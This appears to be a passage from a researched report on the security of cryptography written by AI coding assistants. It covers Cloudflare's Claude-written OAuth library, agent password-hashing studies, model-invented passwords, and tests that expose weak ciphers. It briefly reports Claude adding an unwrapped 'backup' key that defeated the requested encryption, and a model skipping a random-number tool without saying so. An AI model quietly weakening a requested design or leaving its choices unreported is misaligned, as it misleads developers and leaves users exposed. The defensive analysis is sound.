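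ML-KEM is NIST's standard for agreeing on a secret key in a way that should resist quantum computers. The sender uses the receiver's public key to create a shared secret and a ciphertext. The receiver decrypts the ciphertext, encrypts the result again, and checks that the two ciphertexts match. If they don't, the receiver continues with an unrelated random-looking secret. A simplified version could leave out the second encryption and the check, and two honest parties would still agree on a key. But an attacker could send the receiver specially altered ciphertexts, observe which ones still lead to the expected key, and gradually work out the private key.

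OPAQUE is a login protocol in which the server never sees the user's password, even at registration. The user's device disguises the password mathematically and sends it to the server, which combines it with its own secret and sends it back. The device removes the disguise and uses the result to unlock the keys for logging in. An assistant might simplify this by hashing the password on the device and sending the hash. The server still never sees the password, but it now accepts the hash in its place, so anyone who steals the hash from the server's database can log in with it.

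Researchers could measure how often this happens by asking assistants for each scheme by name, once in a language with a maintained library and once in a language without one. They would have to compare the code with the specification step by step, because both simplified versions would still complete an ordinary exchange. The results for languages without a library would also show how often an assistant says it can't implement the scheme safely, which for OPAQUE may be the most useful answer a developer could get.

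## Cloudflare's OAuth library: an encryption design weakened and repaired under review

ZeroClaw's commits show how its cipher changed, but not what anyone had asked an assistant to write. Cloudflare is a company that runs websites and programs on its own network. In early 2025, its engineer Kenton Varda had Claude write most of a library for OAuth, a standard that lets one application act for a user on another, and he copied the prompts into the commit messages. Cloudflare (2025) published the library and invited readers to look through the history.

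The prompts describe an encryption design in some detail. Claude's code broke that design twice, and Varda noticed both times. The library would still have encrypted and decrypted correctly with either flaw.

### What a stolen database should reveal

When a user approves an application, the library gives the application a token, a long random string to send with each request. The library also stores data about the user, called props. Props may contain only a username, but Cloudflare's documentation also shows props containing access tokens for another service, so a leak could expose accounts elsewhere.

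Cloudflare's goal is that someone who copies the entire database learns only "mundane metadata", such as which user approved which application. Varda gave Claude this requirement: "It should be encrypted such that you need a valid token to decrypt."

The difficulty is that the valid token keeps changing. An application first receives a one-time authorization code. It exchanges the code for an access token, which lasts an hour by default, and a refresh token, which it uses to get the next access token. Varda didn't want to re-encrypt the props for each of these, so the prompt asked for key wrapping, which means encrypting one key with another. Kollektiv's *OAuth KV Storage Schema*, a copy of the library's documentation in another project, describes the finished version:

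1. The library generates a random AES-256 key for the user's approval and encrypts the props with AES-GCM. This is the data key.
2. It derives a wrapping key from the authorization code, encrypts the data key with it, and stores the result.
3. When the application exchanges the code, the library uses it to unwrap the data key. It then wraps the data key again, once for the access token and once for the refresh token.
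4. When a request arrives, the library derives the wrapping key from the access token, unwraps the data key and decrypts the props.

The library never stores the tokens themselves. To recognize a token, it stores the token's SHA-256 hash, called the token ID. After the exchange, the record of the user's approval contains these three fields, among others:

| Field | Contents |
|---|---|
| `encryptedProps` | The props, encrypted with the data key |
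| `refreshTokenId` | SHA-256 hash of the refresh token |
| `refreshTokenWrappedKey` | The data key, encrypted with a key derived from the refresh token |

Somebody who steals this record has everything except the token. The design works only if they can't derive the wrapping key without it.

The library always gives AES-GCM a nonce of all zeros. This is safe, though it looks like a mistake, because the library uses each data key for only one encryption and so never repeats a pair of key and nonce. To stay safe, it must generate a new key whenever the props change, and an application can change them each time it refreshes a token. A developer who later reused the old key to save time would expose both versions of the props.

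### How the wrapping key changed

Claude's first working version derived the wrapping key with SHA-256. In outline:

```python
token_id = sha256(token)        # stored in the database
wrapping_key = sha256(token)    # has to stay secret
```

The two values were identical, so the database contained every wrapping key. An attacker could copy `refreshTokenId`, use it to unwrap the data key next to it, and decrypt the props. The attacker didn't need the token, so the difficulty of reversing SHA-256 offered no protection.

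SHA-256 would have been acceptable for either line alone. A reviewer who checked the two uses separately could have approved both.

In the commit message, Varda called this "beautiful code with one big flaw", explained the problem to Claude and asked for a different derivation. Claude switched to PBKDF2 with 100,000 iterations. Varda objected that this "would be very expensive" and was unnecessary for a random token, and suggested HMAC, a keyed hash, with SHA-256 and a fixed key. Claude used a piece of text as the key, which Varda replaced with 32 random bytes for speed. These bytes are visible in the source code.

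| Wrapping key | Can someone with only the database compute it? |
|---|---|
| SHA-256 of the token | Yes, it is the token ID |
| PBKDF2 of the token, 100,000 iterations | Possibly, if the token is longer than 64 bytes |
| HMAC of the token, with fixed text as the key | No |
| HMAC of the token, with 32 fixed bytes as the key | No |

PBKDF2 may have left the hole open because of how HMAC treats long keys. If a key is longer than 64 bytes, HMAC-SHA256 first replaces it with its SHA-256 hash. PBKDF2 uses its input as an HMAC key, so for a token of more than 64 bytes,

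PBKDF2(token) = PBKDF2(SHA-256(token)) = PBKDF2(token ID)

An attacker could derive the wrapping key by running PBKDF2 on the stored token ID. The iterations would barely slow the attacker, who has nothing to guess and so runs PBKDF2 only once per record.

Varda's prompt doesn't give the length of the tokens at that point or the hash function inside PBKDF2, so it isn't clear whether Claude's version had this problem. Tokens are now a user ID, an approval ID and a random secret joined by colons. A user ID in the common UUID format takes 36 characters, so a token could easily exceed 64. The HMAC version avoids the problem because the token is the message and the fixed value is the key.

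### The backup copy of the key

A later commit fixed another fault in Claude's code, which stored an unwrapped copy of the data key in the same record as the encrypted props, in a field called `encryptionKeyJwk`. (A JWK is a standard text format for keys.) Anyone with access to the database could have read the key and decrypted the props, however well the library derived its wrapping keys.

*Reviewing Cloudflare's AI coded Workers OAuth Provider*, an unsigned blog post, reproduces the prompt in which Varda asked Claude, "Doesn't this backup defeat the end-to-end encryption". It did, and Claude removed the backup. According to the library's current documentation, no backup of the key exists.

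The library didn't need a backup, because whenever it issues a new token, the application has just sent a code or refresh token that unwraps the data key. If an application loses all its tokens, the user can approve it again.

Claude may have added the backup for the sake of a function that lists a user's approvals. That function originally returned the props as well, but it has no token with which to decrypt them, and a stored key would have been one way to keep it working. Varda didn't address this problem in the first prompt, but told Claude in the next one that the function should stop returning props. Claude's motive is a guess, since the commit messages contain Varda's side of the exchange but not Claude's reasons.

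It is also unclear how openly Claude disclosed the copy. Varda put "backup" in quotation marks, probably because Claude had used that word in the code. If so, Claude labeled the copy honestly, but a reader still had to realize what it did to the encryption.

### Madden's reading of the changes

Neil Madden, who wrote a book on API security and was the security architect at an OAuth vendor, briefly reviewed the library in *A look at Cloudflare's AI-coded OAuth library* (2025). Madden liked the engineers' encryption design and was impressed by its implementation, but thought that someone less experienced with cryptographic code would probably have missed the flaw in the wrapping key, and that many people wouldn't have questioned PBKDF2 either.

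Madden also approved of the final derivation. HKDF, the standard way to derive keys from a random secret, begins the same way, by computing an HMAC with a salt as the key and the secret as the message. The salt doesn't have to be secret. It only has to ensure that knowing either the wrapping key or the token ID doesn't help in computing the other. Madden would have derived the token ID the same way with a different salt, but considered that a minor change.

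### Is SHA-256 too fast for these secrets?

Aeneas Rekkas, the founder of Ory, was much more critical in his post *Cloudflare, please don't vibe code your own crypto*. He recommends Ory's own OAuth software in the post, which the company sells in competition with Cloudflare's library. That is a reason to check his arguments, though it doesn't make them wrong.

Ory first objects to how the library protects client secrets, which applications use to identify themselves. The library stores SHA-256 hashes of the secrets, and Ory argues that this gives too little protection if somebody steals the database and tries to guess them. Ory recommends PBKDF2 instead.

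Whether that helps depends on how many secrets an attacker has to try. With PBKDF2 at 100,000 iterations, each guess takes about 200,000 times as much work as with SHA-256. On the machine that Specops tested, the times to try every candidate are then:

| Secret | Candidates | SHA-256 | PBKDF2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Password from a list | 10 billion | 0.045 seconds | 2.5 hours |
| 8 random letters and digits | 2.2 × 10¹⁴ | 16 minutes | 6 years |
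| 32 random letters and digits | 2.3 × 10⁵⁷ | 3 × 10³⁸ years | 7 × 10⁴³ years |

PBKDF2 makes a real difference in the first two rows, but in the last row SHA-256 alone already makes the search far from feasible. A designer who wanted a larger margin could add three random characters to the secret, which would multiply the number of candidates by 62³, or 238,328. That is a larger gain than PBKDF2 provides here, and it requires almost no extra work from the server.

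The documentation's sample hash of a client secret, which starts with 5e884898, happens to be the SHA-256 hash of the word "password". Anyone can discover this by hashing a short list of common passwords. The sample is only a placeholder, but a library that let people choose their own client secrets would end up storing hashes like it. According to Madden, Cloudflare's library always generates the secrets itself, so the plain hash is adequate.

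PBKDF2 would also add load to the server. The library unwraps a data key on every request, so using PBKDF2 to derive the wrapping key would require about 200,000 SHA-256 computations each time. Thorgersen (2021), in *OAuth2 client secret hashing*, raised the same concern about Keycloak, an open-source login server, and suggested that SHA-256 might be enough because client secrets are random and longer than most passwords.

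Ory similarly argues in its *OAuth 2.0 security overview* that "using high hash costs is not useful" because most client secrets are generated automatically. The passage was still there in July 2026. Ory does use PBKDF2 for client secrets, with a suggested 20,000 to 50,000 iterations. That is a sensible precaution if even a few customers choose their own secrets, but it doesn't show that SHA-256 is unsafe for long random ones.

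Ory also points out that the library compares hashes with an ordinary equality check. Such a check can stop at the first character that differs, so an attacker who measures response times very precisely might learn how a stored hash begins. That would help the attacker find a password by ruling out guesses whose hashes begin differently, but even the complete hash of a long random secret is useless because there are too many candidates to search. A comparison that always takes the same time would still be better practice, and it is easy to write.

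### Does the HMAC key need to be secret?

The second objection is that the library's HMAC key is public. "No library should ever define static secrets," Ory writes. The fixed value isn't a secret in this design, but its name, `WRAPPING_KEY_HMAC_KEY`, makes it easy to mistake for one, and a scanner that looks for hard-coded keys could wrongly flag it.

Ory acknowledges that an attacker needs a token to decrypt the props, then argues that the token is all they need. That isn't quite right, because the wrapped key and the encrypted props are in the database, so someone with only the token can't decrypt anything on their own. They could send the token to the server while it is valid, but a secret HMAC key wouldn't prevent that, since the server would use the key to answer the request.

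With the public key, an attacker who has both a copy of the database and a user's token, such as an expired one from an old log file, can decrypt that user's props. A secret key on the server would prevent this unless the attacker stole it too. But every application would then have to store another secret safely, and would lose access to all its props if it lost the secret.

Ory's documentation gives a better argument for a secret key. Ory computes the stored part of each token with a secret, so an attacker who can write to the database can't add working tokens. Cloudflare's design lacks this protection. An attacker with write access could invent a token, create props that name any user, and compute the token ID and the wrapped key from public values. The library would find a matching record and decrypt the props. In Cloudflare's usage example, the application then trusts the username in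 the props without another check.

Cloudflare promises only that a leaked database won't reveal the props. Neither scenario breaks that promise, though both are reasons to consider a stronger design. The token ID and the backup key did break it, because they let anyone with a copy of the database decrypt everything.

### What the review caught and missed

Varda asked for a data key wrapped separately for each token, and Claude delivered that with sound algorithms. The prompt didn't name a way to derive the wrapping key, so Claude's use of SHA-256 wasn't strictly a substitution for a method Varda had requested. But Claude broke the security property that Varda had stated in the same prompt. CIPHER suggests that models may follow explicit constraints without enforcing the property behind them, and this case fits that idea. However, it is only one project, and Anthropic has since replaced the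 model several times.

kentonv, Varda's account on the forum Hacker News, gives a more favourable description. Varda had deliberately given Claude an unusual encryption scheme and found that it understood the request and even reasoned about the motivation. Both accounts can be true. Most of the design was in the code from early on, and the two errors that defeated it were each only a line or so long.

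Varda could recognize those errors because he had designed the encryption and knew what a stolen database was supposed to reveal. A user of the library would have had no reason to suspect them, since applications received the right props with or without the errors.

The same review missed a smaller fault. Madden found that the function that generates random tokens favours some characters, and traced this to the first commit. In the usual form of this mistake, a program picks one of 62 letters and digits by dividing a random byte by 62 and keeping the remainder. A byte has 256 possible values, which don't divide evenly by 62, so eight of the characters each have a 5 in 256 chance of being picked and the other 54 each have a 4 in 256 chance. The most likely 32-character token has a probability of about 2⁻¹⁸², compared with 2⁻¹⁹¹ if all characters were equally likely. Nobody can exploit this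 difference, as Madden agrees.

But Madden took it as a sign that the review was less thorough than Cloudflare claimed. Cloudflare's README states that security experts checked every line. Madden counted 21 commits by one developer on the first day, all made directly to the main branch, and saw no sign of a code review. The library also had two more serious faults outside its encryption: a missing check on redirect addresses and a way around a protection for authorization codes. Cloudflare has fixed both. Varda had thought about the redirect check during the design but forgot to make sure it was in the code.

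The project now has written rules for coding agents in *AGENTS.md*, a version of which dates from 2026. In it, Cloudflare states that only token holders can decrypt their props and forbids agents to store tokens or secrets unhashed. Cloudflare also lists about 6,400 lines of tests, whereas Madden had found only basic ones. The rules should help the next agent, but Varda's first prompt contained nearly the same sentence about decryption, and Claude still needed two corrections before its code met that requirement.

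## What coding agents choose when the request leaves the scheme open

Varda's prompt described how the encryption should work. Many people who ask an agent for a login system say nothing about cryptography, so the agent has to choose a password hash and a source of random numbers. Those choices are a good guide to what it might fall back on if a named scheme caused trouble, but they don't measure how often it would abandon one.

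### Twelve sessions with Claude Code and Codex

In *The Security Decisions Claude Code and Codex Make*, Ong and Vikati (2026) had two coding agents, Claude Code with Opus 4.6 and Codex with GPT-5.4, build the same web application. Each agent built it three times with the Python framework FastAPI and three times with the JavaScript framework Next.js, for a total of 12 sessions. In each session, the agent added features in response to six successive prompts, from accounts and file uploads to a production configuration.

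The first prompt asked for registration with an email address and password, but not for any particular way to store the password. None of the 12 applications used a plain hash:

| Agent | Python (3 sessions) | Next.js (3 sessions) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | bcrypt in all | bcrypt in all |
| Codex | PBKDF2 in all, 210,000 iterations | scrypt in all |

Claude Code installed a library every time, while Codex used functions built into Python and Node.js. ChatGPT could have suggested the same functions to the student SA3, who didn't want a library, but it gave salted SHA-256 instead.

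Three runs per combination are enough to show a habit this regular, but too few to rule out lapses. Even if the agents stored a plain hash in 22% of sessions, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing none in 12 sessions. Ong and Vikati tested the products as sold, so the habits could come from the models or from the instructions that Anthropic and OpenAI add.

One later prompt did specify a primitive, HMAC-SHA256, for checking signatures on messages from another service. All six Python applications passed the signature tests. If those tests included a correctly signed message, the agents must have used HMAC-SHA256, because any other function would have rejected the signature. Some of the Next.js applications failed at this feature, and Ong and Vikati don't give the cause.

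Each of the 12 applications underwent 33 exploit tests, eight of which checked for protections that the prompts hadn't requested. Only three applications rejected the password "a", and none limited repeated login attempts.

### Is 210,000 iterations enough?

Ong and Vikati consider Codex's PBKDF2 setting sound and note that it meets NIST's requirements. Those requirements are easy to meet, since the 2010 NIST document recommends a minimum of only 1,000 iterations.

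OWASP recommends 600,000 iterations for PBKDF2 with SHA-256 and 210,000 with SHA-512. CodeAnt AI's *Insufficient-pbkdf2-work-factor-sha512* describes a scanner rule that confirms the second figure. The SHA-512 count is lower because SHA-512 works with 64-bit numbers, which graphics cards handle slowly, so each iteration takes an attacker longer. Codex used SHA-256 with 210,000 iterations, perhaps because the model mixed up the two recommendations, but that is a guess.

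Codex's setting therefore requires 35% of the recommended work per guess. On the machine that Specops tested, ten billion guesses would take about 5.3 hours and cost $26 in rental fees, compared with 15 hours and $75 at 600,000 iterations. Each guess still takes about 420,000 times as much work as with plain SHA-256. By the definitions used here, Codex chose a suitable function but set its work factor too low.

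Ong and Vikati contradict themselves on whether PBKDF2 with 210,000 iterations passed their test. They write that it passes, but they also attribute part of the gap between the agents' Python scores to the format of Codex's hashes.

The scrypt settings for Codex's Next.js applications are not reported. Node.js uses a cost parameter of 2¹⁴ by default, an eighth of the 2¹⁷ that Whited recommends, so these applications may fall short if they kept the default. Claude Code kept bcrypt's default work factor. In Python's bcrypt library that is 12, which meets the recommendations of both Whited and OWASP.

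The static scanners, which read source code without running it, detected none of this. Ong and Vikati ran Bandit and four sets of Semgrep rules, plus two tools that check for vulnerable packages, and got no findings in any of the 12 sessions. A scanner can detect a low iteration count if it has a rule for that, and CodeAnt AI lists such a rule for PBKDF2 with SHA-256.

### Login tokens written by hand

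After a user logs in, each application returns a JSON Web Token (JWT), which the browser sends with later requests. A JWT has a header that names the signing algorithm, a payload that identifies the user, and a signature that covers both. These applications sign with HMAC-SHA256 and a secret that only the server has. Anyone can read the payload, but changing the user ID in it requires a new signature.

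Claude Code used an existing JWT library in all six of its sessions. According to the session table, Codex used a library in three sessions and wrote its own JWT code in two, one in Python and one in Next.js; the table lists the remaining session as unclear. The hand-written code follows the standard format, so it isn't strictly a home-made construction. But whoever maintains the application has to review code that a widely used library would have supplied.

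Code that checks such a token might look like this in outline:

```python
def verify(token):
    header, payload, signature = token.split(".")
    expected = sign(header + "." + payload)   # HMAC-SHA256
    if signature == expected:
        return json.loads(decode(payload))
```

Ong and Vikati found two faults in Codex's Python version. It compares the signatures with `==` and never checks which algorithm the header specifies.

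The `==` comparison has the same timing leak as the one in Cloudflare's library, but here an attacker could use it to log in. They could write a payload that names an administrator, then work out its signature one character at a time by trying each possible character and keeping the one that takes longest to reject. An HMAC-SHA256 signature has 43 characters in this format, so the attacker would have to test only about 2,700 candidates, compared with 2²⁵⁶ for blind guessing. Each candidate would need many measurements, though, because the timing differences are tiny and network delays vary far more. Ong and Vikati call the attack difficult over a network.

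Python's `hmac.compare_digest()` avoids the leak and takes no more effort to write. Codex used the equivalent function in its Next.js version.

The unchecked algorithm matters because the JWT standard allows the value "none", for tokens without a signature. Some early libraries read the header to decide how to check a token, so an attacker could write "none" there, leave the signature empty and get in. The outline above is safe from this because it ignores the header and always computes an HMAC, which an empty signature can't match. Ong and Vikati don't show Codex's code, so it isn't clear whether a "none" token would get through. Even if it wouldn't, the missing check could create a vulnerability later if a developer adds a second algorithm and uses the header to choose between them.

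### Plain SHA-256 and MD5 in older models

Earlier assistants made weaker choices. *Security of LLM-generated Code* (Morkonda, Selim and Assal, 2026) tested seven tools on 81 Python tasks, which produced 567 programs. Although the paper dates from May 2026, the tools ran on much older models, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3. The researchers saw no MD5, but many of the tools used SHA-256 for passwords, and many programs left out the salt unless the prompt asked for one.

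The researchers give no count for SHA-256. The closest figure is 210 findings of poorly protected credentials, but most involved plaintext passwords. One program could also have several findings, and GPT-4o was the judge. Dividing 210 by 567 would therefore not give a meaningful rate.

Not all of these requests left the scheme open. Eight of the 81 tasks concerned stored credentials. All eight asked for a hashed password, and some named bcrypt. Morkonda and colleagues count the weaknesses by tool and type, so their counts don't show whether the tools used bcrypt when the prompt named it.

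Khanmohammadi, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *WildCode Revisited*, searched the code in 82,843 real ChatGPT conversations, rather than responses to prompts written for an experiment, for insecure patterns. The conversations came from a public collection covering April 2023 to May 2024. Hash functions appeared in 264 conversations, and 54 of these (20%) matched at least one pattern. Of the 180 in Python, 41 matched. At least 40 of the 54 matching conversations involved MD5.

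The result isn't a rate for password storage either. A program that used MD5 to find duplicate photos would match, even though that use is harmless. Only two conversations matched the Python pattern for MD5 applied to a password. A program that stored passwords with plain SHA-256 could have passed, because none of the patterns that produced a match covers it. The result does show that MD5 was common in ChatGPT's code at the time, which agrees with what Mousavi and colleagues saw from GPT-4.

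Weak random generators were much rarer. The researchers examined 3,032 conversations whose code generated random numbers and found 17 that used an ordinary generator for a security-sensitive value. Most of the others were presumably simulations and games, so the share among security-sensitive uses must be higher than 17 in 3,032.

Khanmohammadi and colleagues used a language model to classify the messages in 1,214 English conversations whose code had triggered a security warning. Only six follow-up messages were about secure coding, so most of these users probably kept the assistant's first choice.

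### Have the defaults improved?

In *The Illusion of Secure LLM Code*, Singh, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) asked five assistants for a small Python web application with registration and login. The basic prompt called for a "clean" and "production-ready" system without mentioning security. To store passwords, three of the assistants used the password helper in Werkzeug, the library underneath the web framework Flask, and one used PBKDF2. GitHub Copilot with Claude Sonnet 4.5 used a plain hash, which the researchers list only as "SHA".

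When a second prompt added the word "secure", Copilot with Sonnet 4.5 switched to PBKDF2. The added word seems to have caused the switch, but Singh and colleagues report only one program for each assistant and prompt, so chance could also explain it. Copilot with the newer Sonnet 4.6 used PBKDF2 without the extra word.

A third prompt included a summary of NIST's guidelines, with the instruction to use a salted hash "(e.g., Argon2, PBKDF2)" with a work factor. Two assistants returned Argon2id, two returned PBKDF2 and one returned scrypt; none returned a plain hash. The "e.g." allows scrypt, so none of the five departed from the request. Of the study's prompts, this one came closest to requesting a specific scheme by name.

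Rashidi (2026), in *Open-Source Intelligence for Code Provenance*, compared code from nine open-weight models, which anyone can download, with answers on the programming forum Stack Overflow. All 41 of the models' password-hashing programs contained bcrypt, scrypt, Argon2 or PBKDF2, and none contained bare MD5 or SHA-1. Only one of six Stack Overflow answers used a suitable function. Six answers are too few for a reliable comparison, and Rashidi notes that many of the forum's popular answers are old.

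Here are the three sets of results together, with only the basic prompt from Singh and colleagues:

| Study | Programs | Plain hash for passwords |
|---|---|---|
| Ong and Vikati | 12 | 0 |
| Singh and colleagues | 5 | 1 |
| Rashidi | 41 | 0 |

Only one of the 58 programs used a plain hash, which is far better than the earlier results, though the studies differ too much for an exact comparison. Rashidi's count could be slightly too favourable because Rashidi searched the code for the names of suitable functions. A program that tries to import bcrypt and falls back to SHA-256 would have counted as a success.

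The improvement doesn't extend to the hash function's work factor. Only two of the 20 programs Singh and colleagues examined across all their prompts set one explicitly. The others relied on library defaults, which may be fine today but depend on the library and version the developer has installed.

The models do worse with tokens and keys. In Rashidi's sample, about 60% of their JWT programs fixed the accepted algorithm, compared with 35% on Stack Overflow. Codex's Python version lacked this check. Half of the models' programs that Rashidi checked for a hard-coded application key had one. One model's JWT example checks the signature properly, but with the key "your-secret-key" and a comment advising developers to move the key out of the code for production. If a developer overlooks that comment, anyone who guesses the key can sign a token for any user.

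The models in these three studies were all available by July 2026, so the results don't cover later releases. *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (October 2026) describes a new run of tests on programs written for BaxBench, a benchmark that checks web applications for both function and security, using more realistic passwords and other test values. With those values, the programs for one scenario worked under every prompt, but all of them turned out to store a secret in plain text, including those whose prompts contained security requirements. This is a single scenario, but it shows that good password hashing in one application doesn't guarantee that an agent will protect every secret.

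### Passwords that the model makes up

Agents also have to create secrets, such as the password for a new database. The safe way is to run a cryptographic random generator, which takes one command. A language model can instead write a random-looking string itself, one piece of text at a time, as it writes a sentence.

For *Vibe Password Generation*, published in February 2026, the security company Irregular sent "Please generate a password" to Claude Opus 4.6 in 50 separate conversations and got only 30 different passwords. One of them, `G7$kL9#mQ2&xP4!w`, appeared 18 times.

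That password has 16 characters and mixes letters, digits and symbols, so common strength meters rate it as excellent. They assume that a password that looks random was chosen at random. Irregular estimated the real strength by calculating entropy, which measures in bits how unpredictable something is. If a character can take several values with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, its entropy is

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

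With 70 equally likely characters, this gives log₂ 70, or about 6.13 bits. A random password of 16 characters would have 16 times as much, or 98 bits. But 52% of Claude's passwords started with the same letter, G, and another 18% shared a second starting character. For the first position, the formula therefore gives

−0.52 log₂ 0.52 − 0.18 log₂ 0.18 − … ≈ 2.08 bits

Irregular repeated this for each position and added the results, which came to about 27 bits. The attacker then has roughly 134 million possibilities to try, compared with 2⁹⁸ for a random password.

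Irregular could measure entropy more directly for GPT-5.2, because OpenAI's interface reports the model's probability for each character. In one 20-character password, the first character had about 2.19 bits of entropy, and most of the others had less than one bit. The 15th character had a 99.7% probability of being a 2. The whole password had about 20 bits, or about a million possibilities, while a random password of that length would have more than 120 bits.

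Both figures are rough. Fifty passwords are a small sample, and adding up the entropy of each position ignores that one character helps predict the next, which tends to make the total too high. Entropy is also an average over all the passwords, but an attacker would start with the most common one, which appeared 36% of the time in Irregular's test.

A slow password hash can't make up for this. On Specops's test machine, 134 million guesses would take about half an hour against bcrypt with a work factor of 10, and a little over three days against Argon2id.

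Raising the model's temperature didn't help much. At the lowest setting, all ten passwords were `G7$kL9#mQ2&xP4!w`, and at the highest setting Anthropic allows, two out of ten still were.

### How made-up passwords get into projects

A coding agent can run a random generator instead of making up a password, but Irregular found that its choice depended on small details of the request. Claude Code with Opus 4.6 usually ran `openssl rand`, a standard command for random data, when the researchers asked it to "generate" a password, but it wrote the password itself when they asked it to "suggest" one. In one run with the older Opus 4.5, Claude reasoned that the request was too simple to need a tool, but didn't mention this in its answer.

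In many projects, nobody asks for a password at all. The agent needs one to finish setting up a service and puts it in a file. Irregular shows a configuration for the database MariaDB that contains this line:

```yaml
MYSQL_ROOT_PASSWORD: Rt7xK9mP2vNqL4wB
```

Some agents often generated properly random passwords when asked to "set up a secure MariaDB server". When the researchers left out "secure" and asked for a root user in a separate step, the agents sometimes made up the password instead. Copilot likewise switched from a plain hash to PBKDF2 when the request included the word "secure".

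Another of Irregular's examples is a web service that reads its API key from the server's settings. If the setting is missing, the program uses a key written in the source code, `sk-metrics-4f8a9c2e1b7d3f6a0e5c8b9d`. The 24 characters after the prefix alternate between digits and letters. Only about one in 18 million random keys in this format would do that, so the model almost certainly wrote this one itself. The service starts normally without the setting, which makes the mistake as easy to miss as a silent fallback to a weaker cipher.

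GitGuardian, which sells software that finds leaked secrets in code, extends the test to 40 models in *The bot fingerprint detecting LLM passwords*, with 200 passwords from each. Only 35% of Claude Opus 4.6's passwords were unique in this larger sample. The GPT-5 models never repeated a whole password, but they reused parts. For example, the sequence `vQ7!mZ` appeared in 6% of GPT-5.2's passwords.

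The patterns also depend on how people run the model. Claude Opus's passwords always began with a lower-case letter in GitGuardian's sample, but most of the passwords Irregular got from Opus 4.6 began with a capital G. An attacker would therefore need more than one list of likely passwords, or a program that generates guesses from the patterns, which GitGuardian demonstrates with a standard password-cracking tool.

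GitGuardian estimated how common these passwords are by training a simple statistical classifier on its samples and applying it to 34 million passwords exposed on GitHub between November 2025 and March 2026. The classifier labeled about 28,000 of them (0.08%) as generated by a language model. GitGuardian concludes that the problem is not widespread, but the classifier used strict thresholds and probably missed some, and the search couldn't reach passwords in private projects.

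It is harder to establish how many passwords agents inserted unasked, because people also ask chatbots for passwords and paste them in. Of 8,700 code changes that contained a password attributed to an Anthropic model, 41 named Claude as a co-author. That credit is optional, so 41 is a minimum. GitGuardian also found made-up passwords in about 1,800 settings files, where programs keep their keys and database logins.

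## Why the weaker code passes functional tests, and which tests it fails

Functional tests check whether software works for its legitimate users, but weak cryptography only matters when somebody attacks it. If a language model makes up a database password, the database still starts and lets its user in, so a test that connects to it passes. A login page that uses SHA-256 instead of Argon2id also passes its tests.

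### What a functional test can show

A functional test runs code on inputs that a developer chose and compares the results with the ones the developer expected. The usual test of encryption is a round trip, which encrypts a message, decrypts the result and checks that the message comes back. For a key k and a message m,

decrypt(k, encrypt(k, m)) = m

AES-GCM satisfies this equation, but so do XOR with a repeating key and a pair of functions that return the message unchanged. Login tests don't distinguish secure from insecure password storage either. A login system can accept the right password and refuse a wrong one whether it uses Argon2id, uses MD5 or stores passwords in plain text.

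A security property concerns everything that an attacker with realistic computing power could do. Cryptographers often define secrecy with a game. The attacker can have any messages they like encrypted under a secret key. They then submit two messages of equal length, receive the encryption of one of them, picked by a coin toss, and guess which it was. A blind guess is right half the time, so the attacker's advantage is

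advantage = |probability of a correct guess − 1/2|

A scheme is secure in this sense if every feasible attacker's advantage is negligible. Cryptographers believe that AES-GCM meets this standard as long as its nonces don't repeat. An attacker can beat ZeroClaw's old XOR cipher by asking for the encryption of 32 zero bytes. The result is the key, so the attacker can decrypt the next ciphertext and always guess right, which gives an advantage of 1/2, the highest possible.

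Encrypting a message and then decrypting it returns the original with both ciphers. This is true of every message, so testing more messages won't distinguish the ciphers.

### Six checks on five weak programs

Other tests can expose particular weaknesses. Suppose a developer asked for passwords to be stored using Argon2id with OWASP's minimum settings. The developer also asked for messages to be encrypted with AES-256-GCM, with a random 12-byte nonce stored before each ciphertext and a 16-byte tag after it. The table lists five programs that fall short of this request. The SHA-256 program adds a random salt, and the CBC program uses a random IV. "Caught" means the test fails, which alerts the developer to the problem.

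| Weak program | Round trip | Known answer | Tampering | Same input twice | Format and length | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHA-256 for Argon2id | Missed | Caught | Not applicable | Missed | Caught | Caught |
| AES-CBC without a tag for AES-GCM | Missed | Caught | Caught | Missed | Caught | Missed |
| XOR for AES-GCM | Missed | Caught | Caught | Caught | Caught | Missed |
| AES-GCM with a fixed nonce | Missed | Missed | Missed | Caught | Missed | Missed |
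| Argon2id with 8 KiB and one pass | Missed | Missed | Not applicable | Missed | Caught | Caught |

For passwords, the round trip is an ordinary login test.

A known-answer test compares a program's output with a published value for the same input. It catches the three programs that use the wrong algorithm but misses the fixed nonce and the low work factor, because the test supplies its own nonce, salt and settings.

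The tampering test changes one bit of a ciphertext and passes if decryption then fails. AES-GCM with a fixed nonce passes because it still checks its tag and rejects the change. The test doesn't apply to password hashes, which aren't decrypted. Altering a stored hash would lock the user out under both SHA-256 and Argon2id, so it wouldn't reveal the weaker choice either.

If a program encrypts the same message twice, or hashes the same password twice, the results should differ because each run uses a fresh nonce or salt. XOR and the fixed nonce give identical results, so they fail this test. An unsalted hash like the one the student SA4 submitted would also fail, but a salted one passes.

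The format check looks at what the program stores. Argon2 libraries normally produce a string that starts like this:

```
$argon2id$v=19$m=19456,t=2,p=1$
```

A stored Argon2id hash includes the memory in KiB (`m`), the number of passes (`t`) and the number of lanes (`p`), so a test can read both the algorithm and its work factor. The weak Argon2id program would store `m=8,t=1`. For encryption, a test can check the output length. The 12-byte nonce and 16-byte tag make the output exactly 28 bytes longer than the message, whereas XOR adds no bytes and CBC adds an IV and padding. The length check misses a fixed nonce if the program stores it with each ciphertext. If the program leaves the nonce out, the output is 12 bytes too short.

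The timing test sets a minimum time for hashing one password. SHA-256 takes around a microsecond, so even a loose limit separates it from Argon2id. But a poor design could also pass if it is slow, such as a home-made loop that applies SHA-256 a hundred thousand times. Timing doesn't help distinguish ciphers, since XOR written in Python may well be slower than AES-GCM, which most processors speed up with special instructions.

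The format check and the repeated input together catch all five programs, though no single check does. Both take only a few lines. The format check only reads a label, so a function that puts `$argon2id$` in front of a SHA-256 hash would pass, which is a good reason to add a known-answer test.

### Testing the XOR cipher

Here are four of these checks for encryption in Python. `InvalidTag` is the error that Python's `cryptography` library raises when a tag doesn't match.

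```python
def test_round_trip():
    assert decrypt(encrypt(b"pay 1000", key), key) == b"pay 1000"

def test_tampering():
    box = bytearray(encrypt(b"pay 1000", key))
    box[0] ^= 1                     # flip one bit
    with pytest.raises(InvalidTag):
        decrypt(bytes(box), key)

def test_same_message_twice():
    assert encrypt(b"pay 1000", key) != encrypt(b"pay 1000", key)

def test_length():
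    assert len(encrypt(b"pay 1000", key)) == 8 + 12 + 16
```

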